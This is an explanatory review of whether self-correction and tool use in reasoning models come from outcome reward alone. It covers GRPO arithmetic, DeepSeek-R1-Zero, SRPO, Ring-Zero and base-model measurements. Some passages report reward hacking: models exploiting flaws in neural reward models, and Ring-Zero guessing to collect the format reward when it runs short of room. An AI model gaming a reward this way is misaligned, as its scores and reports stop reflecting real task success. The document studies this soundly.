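# Do Tool Use and Self-Correction Arise from Outcome Reward Alone? Separating Emergence from Inherited Habits and Training Artefacts

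## What does it mean for a behaviour to come from outcome reward alone?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers now commonly train such models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program checks their final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. During this training, models often begin to check their own work or switch approaches, and they may call a calculator or code interpreter more often if they have one. The reward depends only on the final answer, not on whether the model does any of these things.

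Researchers disagree about where habits such as tool use and self-correction come from. The reward may have produced them, or the model may have already picked them up from text in which people or other models check their work. Some may be artefacts of the training algorithm or of how researchers counted them. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what happened to the model before reinforcement learning, what exactly earned the reward, and how a reward for answers can change a habit.

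### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The developer trains a network with random initial weights to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this objective reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality or later use. A web-scale corpus contains worked solutions, forum threads where someone spots an error, and a lot of code, so the network learns to continue all of these.

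Many developers then add mid-training, which keeps the next-token objective but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen data mixture. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text than in pretraining. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists preparation for post-training among the purposes of mid-training. A "base model" is the model at the end of these stages, before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

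A base model can already have trained on other models' reasoning and reflection before reinforcement learning begins. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the full training data for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of mid-training, then a shorter stage on long documents. A little over 8% of the mid-training mixture is synthetic "thinking" text, including 1.87 billion tokens of reasoning traces from QwQ, a reasoning model made by Alibaba, and 246 million from Google's Gemini. The developers included this text to lay the groundwork for later stages. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a far larger mid-training stage of 1.15 trillion tokens, which includes reasoning traces from several open models that later reinforcement learning could recombine.

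Supervised fine-tuning usually follows. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes the responses itself, a checker throws away the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest.

Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own attempts, but it scores each one and can make the model less likely to repeat an attempt as well as more likely. When a program or an answer key provides the score, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. When they start from a base model without fine-tuning it on example solutions, they call it zero RL. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

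### What earns the reward

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Wang and colleagues assign a reward of zero to every token before the last and write the return for the whole response as a single number, r(x, y), where x is the question and y is the response. A response that reaches 42 by careful checking receives the same reward as one that gives 42 as a guess.

Other rewards can reinforce checking more directly. A process reward scores intermediate steps, so a sound check may earn credit by itself. A format reward depends on layout, such as whether the reasoning sits between the required tags. A learned reward model is a second network, usually fitted to human judgements of which of two responses is better, and it may come to give higher scores to anything that correlates with those judgements, including careful-sounding prose. If a developer uses any of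 these rewards, it is another possible cause of an increase in checking.

Few experiments are entirely free of such extras. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on an equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. They did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scorer. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between tags, and the model was prompted to reason before answering. Neither the format reward nor the prompt required the model to recheck its reasoning, but both gave it a place to do so, and a strict test of outcome reward would have to vary them.

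### Defining the habits by what they do

Self-correction means fixing a mistake in an earlier step or answer within the same response. A model self-corrects if it writes that 17 × 24 is 398, later recomputes it as 408, and continues with 408, whether or not it announces the change. If it writes "Wait, let me check that" and then repeats 398, it has produced a reflection marker but has not corrected the mistake. If it changes a correct 408 to 398, it has revised its work but introduced an error. Checking a correct answer and keeping it may be useful, but should be counted separately.

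The distinction matters because markers are easy to count. The "aha moment" that Guo and colleagues report is a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait" during reflections. This is evidence of a change in vocabulary, and probably in re-checking too. Finding out whether the re-checks repaired errors requires comparing the working before and after each one.

In tool use, a model writes a request in an agreed form, a separate program executes it, and the result enters the text the model is continuing, where it can affect the rest of the response. A response that contains Python code and then states what the code "would print" involves no tool, because the code never ran. The number of calls doesn't show whether a model uses the results, since it may call a calculator five times and ignore what comes back. Because tool use requires an outside program, it needs separate evidence from reflection.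 DeepSeek-R1 could not use search engines or calculators, so its training provides no direct evidence about tool use.

### One update in numbers

Most experiments in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) splits a GRPO step into four stages: sample a group of responses to the same question, score each one, standardise the scores within the group, and adjust the weights.

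DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained using groups of 16 responses. If 4 responses in a group are correct and score 1, and the other 12 are wrong and score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each response's "advantage" is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The 16 advantages sum to zero. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to their advantages.

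In a group of G responses with n correct, each correct response has an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and each wrong one has an advantage of −√(n/(G − n)), so rare successes carry a large weight.

| Correct out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | no signal | no signal |

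The last row matters because if all 16 responses to a question succeed or all 16 fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

GRPO also gives the same advantage to every token of a response. In a correct response, the decisive step, a pointless detour and a spelling mistake all get +1.73. In a wrong response, even a good check gets −0.58. The algorithm cannot identify which part of a response made it succeed, so it can separate good habits from useless ones only by averaging over many responses. Real implementations limit the size of each change, often penalise drift from a reference model, and sometimes divide by response length, which can bias how long responses become.

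### How an unrewarded habit spreads

The averaging has a simple form, which Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive in the course of a study of a small symbol-rewriting model. Pick any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a re-check of the arithmetic. Let k⁺ be the number of correct responses with the feature and k⁻ the number of wrong responses with it. Adding up the advantages of all responses that have the feature gives

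√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

The factor in front is always positive, so the direction of the pressure depends on the term in brackets, which is the share of successes that have the feature minus the share of failures that have it. The derivation leaves out the limits on step size, the drift penalty and token-level constants, so it gives the direction of the pressure but only a rough estimate of its strength.

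In the group with 4 correct responses, suppose that 3 of the 4 contain a re-check, as do 6 of the 12 wrong ones. Re-checks then occur in twice as many failures as successes, but the update still favours them because their rate is higher among the successes (3/4 − 6/12 = +0.25). If they had occurred in 1 of the 4 successes and 3 of the 12 failures, the rates would have been equal and there would have been no net push. Re-checking can therefore be reinforced without being rewarded directly, as long as it is more common among responses that succeed than among responses to the same question that fail.

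Rejection fine-tuning trains only on successes, without comparing them to failures, so it copies whatever the successes contain, including habits that are just as common in the failures. This makes it a useful control for finding out how much training on the failures contributes.

A habit can also spread under outcome reward without causing success, if it occurs together with something that does. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, using Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model. They first fine-tuned it to begin its answers with either "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", about half the time each. On questions with one label, "Alice" answered properly and "Bob" refused; on questions with another label, the roles were reversed. They then applied reinforcement learning on the first kind of question, with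 a reward only for correctness. The share of "Alice" responses rose from about 0.5 to 1, and accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63. On the same questions with the other label, accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero. The reward did not depend on the name, but "Alice" spread because the experimenters had tied it to correct answers, and refusals under the other label spread with it. They made the link artificially strong, so the experiment shows that a habit can spread this way, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Still, it means that a habit's growth under outcome reward is not enough to show that the habit helps.

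### How fast a rare habit grows

Suppose a base model re-checks its work in 1% of responses, and that re-checking raises the chance of success from 30% to 50%. The simplest way to model what happens in training is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to that share times its advantage over the average. Rad and colleagues describe GRPO in these terms, as a kind of natural selection among ways of answering.

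The log-odds of a share p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about −4.6 for 1% and 0 for 50%. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds rise by the same amount each step, equal to the 20-point gap times the step size. With a step size of 0.5, that is 0.1. The habit therefore needs about 46 steps to go from 1% to 50%, and another 46 to reach 99%.

The habit spreads slowly at first, then quickly. After 23 steps, it appears in only about 9% of responses, and average success has risen from 30.2% to 31.8%. After another 23 steps, it appears in half of all responses, and success has reached 40%. On a chart, this would look like a sudden discovery, although the habit was there at the start and the pressure on it never changed.

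The figure of 46 steps is optimistic because the replicator equation corresponds to an idealised "natural" form of gradient ascent, as Barzdukas and colleagues show. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the quantity that sets a component's weight changes at a speed proportional to the weight itself, so rare components start slowly. In the two-way model of Rad and colleagues, the change in log-odds carries a factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a share of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%, so a habit at 1% moves about 25 times more slowly than one at 50%. If the log-odds rise by 0.1 per step when the habit stands at 50%, the climb from 1% to that point takes roughly 270 steps instead of 46. A real network follows neither law exactly, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, far more than either estimate requires.

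Starting frequencies also influence which habit becomes dominant. Both papers find that, among ways of answering that earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common increases its lead. In Rad and colleagues' model, it eventually replaces the others completely. So if checking by substitution and checking by recomputation work equally well, the reward favours neither, and which one "emerges" may depend on which was more frequent in the base model.

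All this assumes that the habit appears in the sampled responses. If it occurs in 1 response in 1,000, the chance that a group of 16 contains it at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for rare correct answers, where the chance of seeing at least one in n samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ for success probability s. Even when the habit appears, the update may not reinforce it. With the success rates above, half of the responses that contain the habit still fail, and for those responses the update lowers the habit's probability.

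Whether a habit that appears in 1 in 1,000 responses counts as rare depends on the size of the training run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step with 16 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. At a constant base rate, a 1-in-1,000 habit would have appeared about 5,000 times, and a one-in-a-million habit about five times. An evaluation that draws a few hundred samples from the base model would most likely miss the one-in-a-million habit and could well miss the more common one.

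### Reaching what the model never sampled

Outcome reward cannot directly reinforce a habit that never appears in the samples. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical analysis, a way of answering that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. They conclude that RLVR can reweight what the base model already has but cannot reliably extend it.

Two things soften that conclusion. First, probabilities of exactly zero hardly occur in practice. As Wu and colleagues note, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities gives every token some positive probability, and therefore every finite response that the generation rules allow. Many correct responses are so improbable that no realistic number of samples would include one, yet training can make them likely enough to appear.

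The second is that a network computes the probabilities of all its responses from the same weights, whereas the model of Rad and colleagues treats each way of answering as a separate entry in a table. An update that makes one response more likely therefore changes the probabilities of many others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies wrong answers that a checker accepts, gives a formula for this effect. For any group of responses, there is a direction in the space of weights that makes the group more probable. The odds of one group against another rise when the update produced by the reward aligns better with the first group's direction than with the second's. A response can therefore become more likely even if the model never sampled it, though the shared weights can also make an unsampled response less likely.

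Training can exploit this in at least two ways. If a model re-checks its signs on algebra questions and is rewarded for correct answers, it may become more likely to re-check them on a geometry question outside the training set. Training can also improve the parts of a method separately. If a method has three steps, and the base model takes each one 1% of the time, independently of the others, it uses the full method in one response in a million. If each step helps by itself on some easier question, training may raise each to 50%, and the full method then appears in one response in eight. The model can reach that rate without ever having sampled the full method during training.

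### Four accounts of a behaviour's origin

Four accounts follow from this, and they make different claims about the base model.

- Created by reward: the base model has neither the behaviour nor usable parts of it, and reinforcement learning builds it out of variation that had no such function before.
- Composed from existing skills: the base model has the parts but does not join them into the procedure, and the reward favours responses that do.
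- Amplified from the base model: the base model already produces the behaviour at some base rate, measured under the same prompt and sampling settings, and training makes it more frequent.
- An artefact: the apparent new behaviour or gain comes from the design of the reward, the training algorithm, leaked test questions or the measurement.

Whether a behaviour counts as created or amplified by training depends on how many responses were sampled from the base model. Since no response has a probability of exactly zero, "absent from the base model" can only mean "absent from a given number of samples". If a habit does not appear in 1,000 independent responses, its base rate could still be up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

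Composition and amplification are harder to separate, because the answer can depend on whether we examine single tokens or whole responses. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared trained models with their base models token by token and looked at the places where the two diverged most. Under DAPO, a variant of GRPO, only about 5% of the trained model's top choices at those places had a base probability below 0.01. Under another recipe, SimpleRL, almost none did. Training therefore mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible under the base model, which favours amplification. But a response combines many such choices. A sequence of twenty choices that each had a 10% chance has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the base model would almost never produce it. The finding is evidence against training creating token choices out of nothing, but it is compatible with training composing new procedures.

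The artefact account covers two situations. In the first, the behaviour did not really change, but it was measured badly, for instance by counting each "wait" as self-correction. Better measurement exposes this mistake. In the second, the behaviour did change, but for a reason unrelated to solving problems. For example, a quirk of the algorithm might favour longer responses, which leave more room to revise an answer. Fixing this requires a change to the training itself.

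### What "alone" can mean

The claim that a behaviour arises from outcome reward *alone* can mean at least three things. It can mean that the reward had no other component, such as a bonus for checking or for calling a tool. It can mean that nobody fine-tuned the base model on examples of the behaviour before reinforcement learning. Or it can mean that the behaviour does not depend on anything the model learned earlier.

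DeepSeek-R1-Zero meets the condition about examples, because its developers skipped supervised fine-tuning. It nearly meets the condition about the reward, except that the reward includes a format term. Like every pretrained model, it fails the condition of owing nothing to earlier learning, because it could not write a sentence without pretraining. Guo and colleagues attribute its reasoning abilities to "pure reinforcement learning" but also write that pretrained checkpoints "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". These statements are consistent if "pure" describes the procedure after pretraining rather than the behaviour's whole history.

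That history is also unavailable for most models. Ettinger and colleagues observe that the leading open work on RLVR starts from models whose developers released the weights but not the pretraining or mid-training data. An experimenter using such a model can ensure that no demonstrations were added after the base model, but can't tell how many were already in its training data. To address this, Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model whose training data is public.

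It is easier to answer whether a habit still grows when we change either the reward or what the base model learned earlier, while holding the other fixed. If the habit needs both, it makes no sense to attribute 70% of it to one and 30% to the other, just as it makes no sense to divide the area of a field between its length and its width.

Different parts of what looks like a single behaviour may also have different origins. A self-correction includes an opening phrase, a decision about where to recheck, a method of checking, and a repair. The phrase could come from reasoning traces in mid-training and the method from textbooks, while the reward improves the timing. The parts of tool use can also have different origins. A model may know the syntax of a Python call from pretraining on code and learn from the prompt that an interpreter is available. Outcome reward could then make calls more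 frequent on problems where calculation by hand tends to fail, without changing how the model handles an error message.

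## Which results led researchers to say that behaviours emerge?

In its strongest form, the claim is that a large network trained on hard questions, with a reliable check on its answers and enough computing power, will begin to verify its work, reflect and switch strategy because these habits earn reward. Earlier stages of training would then contribute little. Guo and colleagues went further and skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model explores. If so, demonstrations would be a hindrance as well as expensive.

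Researchers base the claim that behaviours emerge on game-playing agents that learned without any human examples, and on a few large zero RL runs in which language models wrote differently as their scores rose.

### Agents that learned without human examples

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero started from random weights and learned by playing against itself, given the rules of each game and a final score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Before each move, a tree search explored possible continuations, guided by the network's move probabilities and its estimates of who would win. Training adjusted the network to favour the moves that the search had visited most and to predict the final result. After four hours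 of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. Once fully trained, it won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72.

Silver and colleagues looked at the 12 chess openings that people played most often in a large online database. AlphaZero discovered all of them during self-play and used them frequently. A system can therefore learn a habit that looks just like a human one without copying it from people.

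A later experiment comes closer to tool use. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put two teams of agents, hiders and seekers, in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 point when the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 point when the seekers could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Agents also lost reward for straying too far from the play area, but they received no reward for touching objects.

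At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to push boxes together and lock them in place as shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use the ramps to climb in. Ten million episodes later, the hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. The researchers expected progress to end there. But by 380 million episodes the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on the box it was holding. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

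No human demonstrated box surfing, and the designers had not foreseen it, so outcome reward can produce a procedure that an agent neither inherited nor copied. However, the designers did supply the objects and make "grab" and "lock" single actions. Runs with small batches never reached the ramp-locking stage, and fewer of the strategies appeared when the environment was less randomised.

These experiments show that reward *can* create tool use, but not that it does so in a pretrained language model. We know that AlphaZero's openings did not come from human games because it was not trained on any. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text in which people check their work, so we can't rule out that its self-checking came from that text.

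Self-play also provides a useful reward from the start, because even when a random player meets a copy of itself, one of them can win. A language model with random weights would get no such signal. If it picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of writing one particular ten-token answer would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. Every group of attempts would score zero, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. Pretraining makes correct answers likely enough to appear among the attempts. Self-play also makes the task harder as the players improve, which a fixed set of mathematics questions does not.

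AlphaZero's search also gave it a training target for every move, which GRPO lacks. Guo and colleagues tried to do the same for text by splitting answers into parts and searching over them, but their supplement lists the attempt as a failure. There were far more possible continuations than in chess. Limiting the search at each point left the model stuck in local optima, and they found it hard to train a network to judge partial answers. The run that made the claim of emergence famous sampled answers without this search and scored them at the end.

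### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

That run started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. The reward combined accuracy and format. The prompt template described a conversation in which the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers. Guo and colleagues kept the template simple so that they could observe what the model did without further guidance.

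On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from fewer than 5 of the 30 problems to more than 23. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%. On MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

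The responses also grew longer throughout training. To measure reflection in them, three experts each suggested words that signal it and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Guo and colleagues found that the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

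The rise could come from longer responses rather than more frequent checking, because "but" and "however" are common in any argument. If responses became five times longer and nothing else changed, the count would also rise fivefold. A rate per thousand tokens would separate these possibilities. The increase also implies that the model already used the listed words at the start of training, at a fifth to a seventh of their later count.

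The spike in "wait" occurred in the same stretch of training as an increase in the response limit. At step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that accuracy and response length both jumped at that step. This seems to conflict with their statement that the growth in thinking time was "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". The higher limit may have revealed an existing tendency, or the timing may be a coincidence. A second run with the old limit would have helped to show which.

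The best-known evidence is a single passage from an intermediate version of the model. The model is given the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1, and has to find the sum of its real solutions. It squares both sides, isolates the remaining root, squares again and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Some lines later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and "an aha moment I can flag here", then goes back to the original equation. Guo and colleagues present this as the model learning to rethink "using an anthropomorphic tone", and as an aha moment for themselves too.

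The printed algebra before the interruption is correct. After it, the model squares both sides again and gets the same equation. The excerpt ends before the answer. So the passage shows the model stopping and starting over without being told to, but not repairing a mistake.

To make DeepSeek-R1, the released product, the developers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples with a conversational, first-person thinking process. They write that R1's vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect heuristics that DeepSeek engineered. R1's chatty style is therefore not evidence about R1-Zero, which more often wrote "we" or avoided the first person.

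### The same recipe on other base models

The choice of base model mattered a great deal, though it should matter little if the reward alone produced the gains. Guo and colleagues first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. As their responses grew longer, these models tended to repeat themselves and made poor use of the extra reasoning. Only models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially, and Guo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity.

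Capacity may not be the whole explanation, because another of their runs succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, for about 10,000 steps. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The failed model was about the same size, so what a model learned in pretraining may matter as well as its size. However, the two runs were not a matched comparison, so other differences could explain the result.

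Another reason Guo and colleagues ran this experiment was to test whether the gains depend on imitating earlier reasoning models. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, so its training data could not include reasoning copied from o1 or its successors. It is harder to exclude such copying for their own DeepSeek-V3 Base, because its web data contained answers written by OpenAI models. The Qwen2-Math run is therefore the most careful test in the paper, and its result counts against the idea that the gains depend on such imitation. It does not rule out imitation of people, who were correcting themselves in writing long before 2024. Guo and colleagues also report only scores for this run and did not count reflective behaviour.

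Zhang, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Kuaishou did count behaviour in a similar run. In *SRPO* (2025), they trained Qwen2.5-32B with the R1-Zero template. A correct answer earned 1 point, a partly correct mathematics answer earned 0.2, and the right format earned 0.2, while mixing languages lost 0.1. The model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47.0% DeepSeek had obtained from the same base model with about ten times as many training steps.

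They counted responses that contained phrases for rechecking ("double check"), hesitation ("wait", "maybe") or exploring alternatives ("another approach"). These phrases were rare early in training but became more common later, which surprised the researchers. The measure has the same weakness as DeepSeek's word list. The hesitation group includes "but", and one match was enough to count a response, so longer responses were more likely to be counted.

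When the researchers trained the model on mathematics alone, its responses grew longer and it re-examined its steps. Training on code alone improved its coding scores, but the model mostly wrote solutions with little analysis beforehand, and its answers to mathematics problems stayed short too. Both kinds of training rewarded correct results, so rewarding correctness does not always produce reflection. This may be because reflecting in prose helps more with mathematics problems than with short programs, at least for this base model.

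Zhang and colleagues also saw the model solve a mathematics problem and then, unprompted, write a program to verify the answer. They describe this as evidence that it had mastered tool use. But the model had no interpreter to call mid-response during training, so it was writing code to check its answer rather than using a tool.

### Ring-Zero

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026), from Ant Group and Renmin University of China, reports the largest run of this kind. The researchers applied zero RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active at once. A response could earn one point for a correct answer and one for the required format. They checked answers to the easier problems with simple rules, and used another language model to compare answers with the reference solution once the problems became harder.

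After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026. A 104-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 65.3%. The later stages raised the larger model's score to 92.5%, but the first stage is a cleaner test of outcome reward because the later ones added other influences. In the self-distillation stage, for instance, the developers kept the shortest correct solutions, had the model cut passages it judged redundant, and fine-tuned the base model on the result.

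Tang and colleagues report that five behaviours emerged spontaneously, and they illustrate each with examples:

- *Self-verification.* Asked for the volume of liquid in a partly filled horizontal tank, the model derives an answer, compares it with a known formula and then goes back over its integration.
- *Parallel reasoning.* On a probability puzzle, it tries a second line of argument before settling on an answer.
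- *Structured formatting.* It divides its work into numbered steps.
- *Anthropomorphism.* It makes human-sounding asides, such as "brain fart" after a possible slip or "nailed it" after a success.
- *Context anxiety.* It abandons a long solution and guesses, apparently because it is running out of room.

The researchers call these behaviours "optimal" solutions that the model found from scratch. They see the behaviours as an example of the "bitter lesson" of AI research, which is that general methods with more computation eventually beat hand-designed ones.

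The examples suggest that different behaviours have different origins. The numbered steps may owe something to the prompt, which asked the model to reason step by step. Tang and colleagues themselves trace the human-sounding asides to internet forums and other informal writing in the pretraining data. In the verification example, the model introduces its known formula with the words "Looking up similar problems", although it had no means of looking anything up. It presumably learned that phrase from text by people who could look things up.

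The reward offers a simpler explanation for "context anxiety". A response that hits the length limit before closing its tags scores 0, a wrong guess in the right format scores 1, and a correct guess scores 2. Guessing therefore scores higher than running out of room, even if the guess is almost certainly wrong. In the printed example, the model has to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal. It stops and answers 20, but the full count is 110. Reinforcement learning could well have produced this habit, but the format reward can explain it even if correct reasoning contributed nothing.

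The tank example is the closest to self-correction, but the model's answer is right and every check confirms it. As with DeepSeek's aha moment, the text shows the model rechecking its work but contains no error for it to find.

The smaller Ring-Zero model, with 104 billion parameters, is harder to reconcile with the strong claim. It needed a hand-designed reward to guide it towards structured formatting and self-verification, so outcome reward alone was apparently not enough, even in a model much larger than most that academic groups train. Tang and colleagues take the contrast with the larger model as evidence that scale makes such rewards redundant. They may be right, since a larger model may be better at discovering useful strategies. But a larger model also absorbs more from its pretraining data, so it may already have checked its work more often than the smaller one before training with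 rewards began.

Measuring how often both base models show these behaviours would help to decide between these readings. Tang and colleagues write that a base model "rarely generates step-by-step derivations", but they give no rates for self-verification or the other four behaviours in either model, before or after training.

Elsewhere in the same paper, they limit the claim. They write that reinforcement learning "cannot magically invent" a mathematical concept or proof technique that pretraining did not cover, and that pretrained knowledge forms "a rigid upper bound". They also describe early training as unlocking dormant abilities. This is hard to reconcile with strategies being discovered from scratch, unless "from scratch" means only that nobody supplied demonstrations after pretraining.

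### Large gains, missing baselines

| Trained model | Size | AIME 2024 | Evidence about behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | 7 billion | 22.3% | None beyond scores |
| SRPO | 32 billion | 50.0% | Share of responses with listed phrases; examples |
| Ring-2.5-flash-Zero | 104 billion | 71.2% | Statement that checking needed an extra reward |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 billion | 77.9% | Counts of ten words; one well-known passage |
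| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, first stage | 1 trillion | 89.1% | Examples of five behaviours |

The scores leave little doubt that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a base model's mathematics without any demonstrations during that stage of training. Three organisations have reported this, using base models from at least three families. The trained models also write longer responses and use more words associated with checking.

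It is less clear that the new habits caused the gains. Guo and colleagues write that reflection and the exploration of alternatives substantially boosted performance, but their evidence is that these habits and performance increased during the same training run. Many other skills, including algebra, may also have improved during that run. A direct test would stop the trained model from re-checking its work and measure how much accuracy it lost.

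These runs also did not vary the reward while keeping everything else fixed, so they cannot show how much of the change depended on rewarding correct answers. Most importantly, they give no base rates for verification or self-correction, so they cannot show whether training created these behaviours or amplified existing ones.

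## Was self-correction already present before reinforcement learning?

Anyone with a base model's weights can measure how often it writes reflective phrases by giving it the training questions and reading its output. Soon after DeepSeek published R1-Zero, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for several model families in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* and found reflective phrases before any reinforcement learning.

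### Asking base models directly

The experiment used 500 questions from the MATH training set, spread evenly over its five difficulty levels. The base models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama 3 families. Each model answered every question eight times at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, giving 40,000 responses per model. At temperatures near 0, a model almost always picks the most likely token, while at 1 it samples tokens according to its own probabilities.

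The Qwen2.5 models reflected most, with phrases such as "recheck", "rethink" and "try again". Rho-Math-7B wrote "re-evaluate" and "check again", and DeepSeek-Math-7B wrote "let's think again". The researchers found none in Llama-3.1-8B's responses. They checked the phrases by hand and left out "wait" because it did not reliably signal reflection. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as a base model, already corrected itself on a question that another team had used to illustrate the aha moment after training.

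None of these was the model that DeepSeek had trained. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, tested that model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's prompt. It produced what the researchers call "a decent amount" of self-reflection, though less than R1-Zero. In a question about Pascal's triangle, V3-Base breaks off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then writes a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. As in the famous R1-Zero passage, the model starts over without having made a visible mistake.

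The follow-up searched responses for 15 phrases and also had GPT-4o-mini judge them, so that each method could screen out the other's false positives. The phrase search flags "increase k and check again" even when it only describes a search procedure, and GPT-4o-mini sometimes labelled ordinary trial and error as reflection. The researchers then counted a question as reflective if at least one of its eight responses contained reflection. This is a reasonable test of whether the habit exists, but it makes the habit look more common than it is. If 1% of responses contain reflection, independently of each other, about 7.7% of questions will count as reflective.

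Even the finding of absence was fragile. The pilot found nothing in Llama-3.1-8B, but the follow-up reports that Llama models often write "think again".

### How the prompt and the temperature move a base rate

A prompt template is the fixed text that surrounds each question. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero's template, a template from Qwen's mathematics models, and no template. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base often continued the question instead of answering it, and R1-Zero's template helped it answer. The Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, answered every question without a template. The researchers suspect Alibaba pretrained them on questions joined to their answers.

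Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2% without a prompt template, 26.5% with Qwen's template and 0.0% with R1-Zero's. Anyone who measured this model's self-correction under R1-Zero's template would probably find very little, and could then credit reinforcement learning with creating a habit that the prompt had suppressed. The choice of template can also inflate the apparent gain from training. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 7.9% with R1-Zero's template and 33.1% with none. Given suitable training questions, reinforcement learning brought it to roughly 40% in both cases, an apparent gain of about 32 points with the template and 7 without it.

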